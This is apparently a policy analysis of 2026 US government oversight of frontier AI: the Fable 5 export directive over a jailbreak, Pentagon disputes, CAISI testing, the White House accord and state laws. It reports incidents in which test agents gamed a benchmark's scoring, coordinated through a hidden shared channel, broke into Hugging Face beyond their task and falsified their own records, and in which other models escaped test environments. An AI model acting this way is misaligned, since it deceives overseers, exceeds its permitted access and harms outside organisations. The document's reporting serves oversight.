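David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave a fuller explanation that weekend. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused, and the administration reluctantly turned to export controls. He described the result of the jailbreak as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Semafor reported that officials also suspected a group linked to China had used the jailbreak, but did not report why. Anthropic said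 the White House had never raised this with the company.

According to Anthropic, the jailbreak was minor. Amazon's researchers had essentially asked Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, and in one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested at least eight other models, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Anthropic's own much weaker Haiku 4.5. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all of them could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, withholding Fable 5 would not have kept this particular ability from Chinese military intelligence.

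Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings, and that the researchers had asked questions any defender might ask.

Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the problem, and it chose which expert to consult. But it named the models it had tested, so others could check its findings, while the government's public case rested mostly on officials' descriptions. Officials had better grounds for worrying about jailbreaks in general. Anthropic itself expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities.

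The restriction was also a poor match for the danger, because the letter did nothing to stop an American criminal, who could use a jailbreak as easily as a Russian spy.

### How access returned

Anthropic sent technical staff to the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote again to say safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, as Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies got access, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The exemption covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic, but it didn't extend to Fable 5.

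The model with fewer safeguards came back first because officials trusted the people who would use it. Executive Order 14409 provides for the same kind of early release to partners, although agencies hadn't yet finished the order's framework.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help write standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but caused more false alarms during ordinary programming.

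Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards too, it is hard to see why the model had to be shut down for more than two weeks. Kessler told the House hearing that the directive was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and named CAISI as the office that does such assessments. A Chinese financial news site had reported that CAISI played no central role. Without a report from CAISI, outsiders can't tell whether its testers supported the shutdown.

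Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models, help from its technical staff and a large allocation of computing power. It had already been giving government testers early access for nearly two years, so the directive expanded existing cooperation.

### Is using a model from abroad an export?

The legal basis for the letter was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian goods, software and technology for reasons of national security. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Under the department's "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, if a company gives a controlled chip design to a Chinese engineer in California, the rule treats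 that as an export to China.

The department normally publishes a rule listing what it controls. But it can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company needs a licence for particular exports, effective immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to China. According to Kessler, the letters don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

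Lutnick cited two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows an "is informed" letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

The biggest legal difficulty is whether an ordinary user receives any technology. A Fable 5 user sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a "release" of the model stretches the term considerably. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. Its deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs,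 even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Mayer Brown adds that the department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software isn't an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that existing law doesn't cover it.

Another problem is that the letter applied to every foreign person in the world, while the regulation on military intelligence applies only to a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but it knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on that ground.

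Supporters of the directive could cite distillation, in which someone trains a new model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has repeatedly complained that Chinese developers do this with its models. A user who collects millions of answers can copy capability without seeing any weights, which is a serious reason to adopt a policy restricting access. It is a weaker reason to interpret the existing rule as restricting access, because the rule doesn't treat object code as a release even though someone could reverse-engineer it.

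Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more sympathetic to the government than most. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he called the government's authority plausible and suggested that dangerous answers might be controlled technology, for instance if they helped someone build tools for a cyberattack. But he wrote this before Bloomberg published the letter, which restricts the two models without mentioning particular kinds of answer. Export law clearly fits a foreign employee handling the weights, but it fits a foreign customer asking questions much less well.

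No court settled whether the Commerce Department's legal theory was valid, so the department can use it again. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the company's claim of "existential" harm to its business. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to a notice from its lawyers, Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

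### Does this amount to licensing?

For two and a half weeks, Anthropic needed a licence to offer two of its models to most of the world, and the government could refuse it. This was licensing by any ordinary definition, but it didn't breach the clause against licensing in Executive Order 14409 because Lutnick used a different law. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticised the administration for having "reached past" its own order to use the fastest and least accountable power available.

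It is less clear whether the whole industry now has a licensing regime. An administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the government first. Another person familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime" and predicted that companies wouldn't defy the White House. When the controls ended, Lutnick posted that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), though a truly voluntary scheme would not involve approval.

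However, the letter went to one company, and the administration said it didn't consider other models on the market an equal threat. There is no general rule, application form or published standard, but the government has shown it can impose a licence on a model whenever it wants to. Nearly every commercial model has foreign users, and a company that can't quickly separate them from other users has to shut the model down for everyone. Developers could reduce this power by building a way to verify users' nationality, though their customers would probably object.

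In some ways this is worse for a developer than ordinary licensing, where an applicant knows what to prove. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House used *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026) to ask Lutnick for the missing rules. Their 12 questions included what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities, who could restore access, and whether the department had followed the public notice process for emerging technologies.

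### The Pentagon dispute

The government can also use its position as a customer to pressure a developer. Anthropic sold Claude to the military but prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), he gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and the company refused the day before the deadline.

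Trump and Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk and ordered every federal agency to permanently stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military business (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

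Hegseth had relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic had to fight in two courts. It won in California in August. According to Huamani's *Judge* (2026), an Associated Press report, Judge Rita Lin found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising officials, and had no real basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model.

On 25 September, a divided appeals court in Washington let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its supply chain under a 2018 procurement law. The law covers sabotage, malicious functions and other ways to "manipulate" a system. Anthropic argued that it was meant for hostile actors, but the majority held that only the company's conduct mattered, not its motives. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop deceptive and subversive acts. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the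 Range of Activities* (2026), an article by the technology trade group CCIA, warns that the Pentagon could now treat a supplier as a security risk for openly enforcing the limits in its own contract.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

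The dispute was about how the military could use Claude, so the September ruling doesn't let the Pentagon exclude a company simply for refusing a safety test. But the judges deferred heavily to officials on national security, and the Pentagon could argue that a model nobody in government has examined is a risk to its systems.

A milder version of this pressure would be acceptable. Any large customer may insist on testing a product before buying it, and a developer that dislikes the condition can sell to someone else. Banning contractors from unrelated business with a supplier goes much further, because it uses the government's buying power to cut the supplier off from other customers.

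This pressure has limits, since agencies often want the products. Federal agencies were among the first to get Mythos 5 in June, the same month Hegseth celebrated throwing Anthropic out of his department. Investors may matter more than contracts. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in May and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove points out that buyers would have to consider the risk of the government switching off the company's main products.

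### Who has declined or delayed?

Amodei's refusal to withdraw Fable 5 is the clearest case of a frontier developer turning down a government request. The government overrode him within hours, even though Anthropic had taken part in testing. He was refusing to recall a product, however, rather than declining a review.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, another developer took the opposite course. It announced a new generation of models and said that, at the government's request, it would release them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Mayer Brown doesn't identify the company, which called this a "short-term step" and expected a wider release in the coming weeks. The government didn't need to send a letter or require a licence, but the company made its decision while Anthropic's public model was still offline, so it had seen what refusal could lead to.

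Developers that stay out of CAISI's programme have not automatically been punished. Meta, for example, had no announced testing agreement in May 2026 and sold its products as usual. This offers only weak reassurance to a company whose next model is as good at hacking as Mythos 5.

Even without threats, developers have good reasons to take part. CAISI's testers found flaws that OpenAI had missed, and they can draw on classified knowledge that private testers lack. A favourable government test may also help a company defend a release later, as CAISI's opinion of Fable 5's safeguards seems to have done. A scheme with enough of these benefits could attract most developers without Kessler's warning.

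### Emergency powers and the cost to cooperation

The government needs some power to act in an emergency. On 12 June the order's review framework was still seven weeks from its deadline. Ordinary rulemaking takes months, and jailbreak instructions can spread worldwide in hours. If Fable 5 really had become a weapon that anyone could use, officials couldn't reasonably have left the decision to the company earning money from it. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had taken the warning seriously and paused access.

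Anthropic accepts part of this argument. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The two sides disagree more about what officials should have to prove before using this power than about whether it should exist.

Using the power without such rules makes it riskier for developers to be honest. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the directive could discourage them from being transparent with the government about future models. Anthropic initially responded by promising more access than before, though. But officials can check whether they have received a model much more easily than whether the developer has disclosed every worrying result from its own tests. CAISI's work on Anthropic's classifiers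 went well partly because the company had handed over a list of known weaknesses, and a company that feared the government's reaction would probably start by leaving weaknesses off such a list.

In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues for a standard way to evaluate such risks and for proportionate remedies. For instance, officials might have asked Anthropic to block one type of request for a few days while CAISI checked Amazon's report.

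To choose a proportionate remedy, both sides would need to roughly agree on how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily people can find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score close to zero for added ability, since weaker models could do the same things. It might score high for ease, since it took little more than asking the model to fix some code. The June proposal didn't explain how to combine the four scores, so two honest assessors could still have disagreed about whether to leave Fable 5 online.

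## Which risks does the testing miss, and does the September 2026 accord cover them?

Government testers mainly check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, usually shortly before or after its release. They see much less of how models behave inside the companies that build them, and they have no instructions to test American models for discrimination. In July 2026, AI agents broke into another company's systems during one of OpenAI's own tests, and a review before release would not have prevented the break-in. The accord that six companies signed with Trump in September covers such events, but each company arranges its own checks and faces no penalty for failing them.

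### Coverage by risk and stage

The table shows which risks CAISI's agreements, Executive Order 14409 (the "June order") and the accord reach, and when.

| Risk | Training | Internal use | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Accord | Accord; CAISI if the company shares the model | CAISI, June order, accord | CAISI, accord |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Accord | Accord; CAISI if the company shares the model | CAISI, accord | CAISI, accord |
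| Models acting against instructions | Accord | Accord | Accord; CAISI in part | Accord; CAISI in part |
| Discrimination and civil liberties | None | None | None | None |

The June order covers only one of the 16 cells. Its threshold is based only on hacking ability, and the framework reportedly exempts open-weight models. The government's 30 days are counted back from a planned release to partners, so there is no date to count from if a company keeps a model for its own use.

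CAISI's agreements are broader, since they include biology and chemistry and continue after release. CAISI can also study a model that a company is still using only internally, if the company offers it.

CAISI only partly covers the third row. It has tested whether attackers can hijack agents, and it searches its own test records for cheating, but nobody has told it to find out whether a model would evade its developer's control. Biden's 2024 memorandum covered part of that question.

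The same memorandum had included discrimination and other civil rights issues. Only CAISI's work on censorship in Chinese models and the rule against buying models with an ideological bias remain, and neither would detect a model that marks down job applicants because of their race. The administration hasn't given testing for discrimination to another office either, though there is a reasonable case for doing so, because CAISI is tiny and its main advantage, access to classified knowledge, doesn't help in testing a hiring tool. Civil rights law still applies to an employer that uses such a tool.

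The accord appears in 12 cells, more than the other two combined. But in those cells, a company has promised to watch its own models, and government testers may not be involved.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent is given a program with a known flaw and has to break in. The agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data held in the target system. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some based on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on an internal model the company called "highly persistent".

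The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR found that some of the tasks were accidentally impossible because nobody could exploit the flaw in question. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but one of them found a way to leave messages in software that they all shared. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in five days.

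Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They wrongly assumed that the scoring program would also read their records and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. So hundreds joined larger projects to fool or tamper with the scoring program, and one agent handed out many of the assignments.

The attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing company, grew out of these projects. It began on 11 July and involved about 700 agents. According to METR, they seemed to be mainly seeking information on how the scoring worked, and they joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task. Agents also practised falsifying their own records and managed to falsify small parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated.

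This incident belongs in the table's third row because OpenAI had not asked the agents to attack anyone. It also belongs in the first row because the agents' skill at hacking turned cheating on a test, which is usually a nuisance, into a break-in.

### Could a review before release have caught it?

A review before release could not have caught the break-in itself, which happened while OpenAI was still testing what its models could do. One of the models was internal, and agencies didn't finish the June order's framework until August. Even with the framework in place, OpenAI could have run the same test before telling the government anything.

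CAISI might have caught the tendency to cheat if it had given an earlier version of these models impossible tasks and then searched the records for agents looking for shortcuts. It might then have warned OpenAI to separate the agents better.

The agents' behavior as a group would have been much harder to foresee. METR found that together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Testing one agent at a time would miss this. Testers would have to run large numbers of agents together for days and then review what they did, which is expensive. METR used roughly $400,000 in computing credits on its investigation, equal to 4% of CAISI's annual budget.

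OpenAI had the best chance of preventing the attack. The message board was active for more than two days before the attack began, so good monitoring could have revealed the problem in time. An inspection before the test might have revealed it even earlier. As METR understands it, the makers of the shared software had not specifically designed it to keep its users apart. An inspector who asked how OpenAI was isolating its agents could have found that weakness without knowing anything about the models.

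OpenAI afterwards let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spend six days at its offices. METR praised OpenAI for sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and its report is frank about what the agents did. But OpenAI set the scope of their work, which left out a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes.

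METR took no payment apart from the computing credits, but it acknowledges that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its editing decisions. It stands by its findings. Still, an investigator who depends on future invitations is in a weaker position than one with a legal right to enter.

METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but suggests a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. Neither the June order nor the accord gives investigators a right to the access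 they would need, and CAISI's agreements depend on the company's consent.

### Tests as a source of danger

Other companies have had similar accidents. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta had also disclosed a testing incident (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In October, a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*).

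A serious test of hacking ability is dangerous because testers give a capable model tools and a difficult goal, often with its safeguards removed. CAISI and its foreign counterparts also test models this way, so a model could escape from their practice networks just as it could from a company's. More testing would create more chances for a model to escape, unless testers also improved containment.

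That is a good reason to inspect the test environment before a test starts, but not to test less, because an untested model would have similar opportunities on customers' computers, with fewer people watching. Neither CAISI's published agreements nor the June order provides for inspecting the test environment when a company runs its own tests.

### The accord's four layers

Trump and the companies' leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency ANI, describes nearly all of its text. According to ANI, the signing followed suggestions from technology executives to slow frontier development or risk losing control of it. The accord doesn't slow anything. It asks each company that trains and deploys frontier models to set up four layers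 of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment" in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also ensure that models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work as intended and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
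4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

"Alignment" here means roughly whether a model does what its developer intends. Lutnick left alignment off CAISI's task list in 2025. The accord brought it back and assigned it to the companies.

The first layer fits the Hugging Face incident well. The clause on unintended access isn't limited to any stage, so it applies even though a lawyer might argue that an internal evaluation is neither training nor deployment. The accord therefore covers a company's own tests, unlike the June order.

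The words "as intended" weaken the second and third layers, because each company decides what it intends. OpenAI meant to isolate its agents and failed, so an auditor could have reported a fault. If OpenAI had never planned to isolate them, its controls might have passed. An auditor needs an outside standard to say that a company's planned controls are inadequate, and the accord doesn't contain one, though the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

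Many of the accord's measures were not new. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that the leading developers already had internal controls, which sometimes fail. OpenAI has disclosed that the model behind the Hugging Face breach got around a mechanism meant to keep it off the web. The accord's outside auditors and board committees are therefore more likely to make a difference than another promise of good controls.

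None of the four layers includes a report to the public or the government, although the signatories wrote that the layers would give the public confidence in the technology. The auditor reports to the board committee, which could keep everything it learns private.

### Who signed and who didn't

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. By December the White House was listing Musk's company as SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

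The signatories only partly overlap with the companies CAISI had announced agreements with by May:

| Company | CAISI agreement announced by May 2026 | Signed the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | No |
| Meta, Nvidia | No | Yes |
| Amazon | No | No |

A company that takes part in only the government testing or only the accord misses a useful check. CAISI can test Microsoft's models, but Microsoft is not part of the accord, so CAISI cannot cite it if the company's internal controls are weak. Meta and Nvidia have promised to hire auditors, who may lack the classified knowledge that government testers have.

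Unlike the framework under the June order, the accord does not exempt open-weight models. This matters for Meta and Nvidia, which have both released such models. But covering open-weight models helps mostly before release. Once people run a model on their own machines, its developer can't monitor what it does there, whatever the accord says about deployment.

### The task force

On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to work on AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Emil Michael of the Pentagon, Scott Kupor, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. The vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks are also members, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026).

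The task force adopted its charter on 15 October. It then had 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. As Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports, it asked the president's science advisers to assess three areas of risk:

- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and other work with both peaceful and harmful uses
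- "model control and accountability"

The third area could cover much of what CAISI's testing leaves out, including agents that ignore their instructions. Discrimination is again missing. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report, based on a White House account, that the first meeting didn't discuss any new laws or rules.

Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the accord. Michael is in charge of building a system through which companies would warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems.

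The task force had already told companies, after the visa applications came to light, to report rogue behaviour and correct it immediately. Its leaders warned that "delayed notification" and inadequate fixes would "not be tolerated". Gold described this as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

A reporting system would be better than learning about incidents from company blog posts, and it would help the government notice when several companies had the same problem. But a company can report only what it has noticed, and the agents in OpenAI's test were working on ways to falsify their records. Unless a law required reporting, a company could also decide that an embarrassing incident was too minor to mention.

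### What is due by January

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the six signatories. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company then committed to:

| Due by | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
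| 31 December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check that it is keeping to the accord |

Companies have only four weeks to choose an auditor for a kind of work that few firms have done. Each company must also hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due. An auditor hired that early could help the company write better standards, but would then be judging its own advice.

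There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet every deadline in the table before an auditor examined any model. The commitment on boards is the weakest. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying that companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by the end of January.

It isn't clear whether the six companies will share one set of minimum standards or each write their own. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the task force will communicate with them through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. That would make a common standard easier to agree on, though the least willing company would have a lot of influence over it.

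### Can securities law make the accord stick?

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Vice President JD Vance praised working with the companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the accord's terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

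Self-policing may have more legal force than it appears to. Kupor and other officials see outside audits and reports to boards as an alternative to traditional regulation, and the law already handles many corporate risks this way. Clayton knows that system well because he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, in Trump's first term.

If an auditor tells a board committee in writing that the company's test agents can reach one another and perhaps the internet, the directors can no longer say they didn't know. If the company then assures investors that its tests are secure, and an incident sends its shares down, investors can sue for fraud with the auditor's report as evidence, and the commission can investigate. Directors who foresee this have a strong reason to fix the problem before that happens.

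This pressure would apply to most of the signatories. Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company are publicly traded, and Anthropic has been preparing to go public. It is also illegal for private companies to defraud their investors. Ferguson's commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might pursue a company that plainly broke a public promise.

The main objection is that companies choose and pay the auditors who judge them. They can pick a lenient firm or give a good one very little to look at. Companies choose their financial auditors too, but the law requires those audits and sets rules for the auditors' independence. Since 2002 a separate oversight board has also inspected the firms that audit public companies. The accord includes no legal requirement for audits, no independence rules and no oversight board.

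A shared standard would help a little. Deutscher mentions an existing framework for AI safety audits that the startup AIUC developed with input from several AI companies. Auditors who all used the same detailed framework would find it harder to ignore an obvious weakness, but someone independent of the companies would still have to check the auditors' work.

Securities law also protects people other than investors only indirectly. A company has to worry about a danger that could greatly affect its share price. A catastrophic cyberattack would do so, but an agent that briefly entered a small charity's computers might not, and investors may never hear about a near miss. A company can also reduce its legal risk by making few public claims about safety. Since the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, the threat of lawsuits could lead them to publish less.

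There is no penalty for missing a deadline either. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a blog post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

A signatory may worry more about the administration than about its shareholders. In June, the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models off the market within hours, and a company that ignores a White House deadline can expect little sympathy next time. That gives the companies a reason to hire auditors on time. It will be easier to judge whether they hire demanding ones if they publish the auditors' names and what they have asked them to examine.

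## Which binding rules exist or have been proposed?

No law in the United States requires a developer to let the government test a frontier model. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. One bill in Congress would make federal testing compulsory, and another would require outside audits and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027.

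### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. His office called it the country's first frontier AI safety law, as quoted by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). It applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in Biden's revoked order. Some duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

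Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new model it releases. It must also tell the state about any critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

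Large developers also have to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, according to the bill digest published by CalMatters, a nonprofit news site. The state office therefore has a legal right to information that CAISI can only request. SB 53 exempts these summaries and the incident reports from the state's public records law, so the public has no legal right to see them.

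The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm ZwillGen. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. A fine that size wouldn't deter a rich company, but a public finding that it had broken its own safety framework might.

SB 53 requires no tests by the government or anyone else outside the company. A developer only has to describe how it uses outside assessors. This helps explain why Anthropic could support the bill. A California State Assembly committee analysis recorded that support before the bill passed. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce wanted amendments.

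It is unclear whether California's SB 53 required OpenAI to report July's break-in at Hugging Face. The law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, unless the developer was running a test designed to provoke deception. OpenAI's agents falsified some of their records during a test of hacking. But the deception must also show a materially greater catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could argue that it didn't.

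New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, covers much the same companies and also requires them to publish their safety plans. It gives them only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed had fines ten times as high and would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated the lower fines and the removal of the ban.

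The European Union's AI Act imposes more obligations on the same companies. They must test their most capable models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

### Attempts to override the states

Preemption means a federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Developers generally prefer one national rule to 50 different ones, and the Trump administration has supported preemption since 2025. The difficulty has been agreeing on what, if anything, should replace the state laws.

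In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without setting federal safety rules in their place. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Later that year, Republican leaders failed to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill.

Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. An order can't cancel a state law by itself, so he told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered onerous.

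The order also called for a legislative proposal, which the White House published in March 2026 as the National Policy Framework for AI. In it, the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and advised against creating a new federal regulator. On frontier models, it mostly wanted security agencies to understand what the models could do. The Congressional Research Service quotes the framework's recommendation to "establish plans to mitigate potential concerns" in consultation with industry. This is compatible with the voluntary testing CAISI already does and would put no duty on developers.

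Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have since proposed instead to replace the state laws with federal duties. They first did so in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June, the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The draft would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model".

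The draft Great American AI Act could preempt three state laws on frontier developers, according to the law firm DLA Piper in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The extent of preemption is uncertain because the draft protects state laws on what happens at or after a model's release, and California's SB 53 requires reports on new models at release. A court might have kept that requirement and struck down the rest of SB 53.

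Preemption under the draft would apparently start at once, but large developers would have a year to publish a federal framework. Until then, they might have no enforceable duty to have one.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets. States could still protect children and regulate how people use AI, and they would keep their general laws. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and sue developers for breaking the federal rules, so a state that lost its own law would keep some power over the companies.

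### The main federal proposals

By September 2026, members had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. These four proposals would do the most to change how frontier models are tested:
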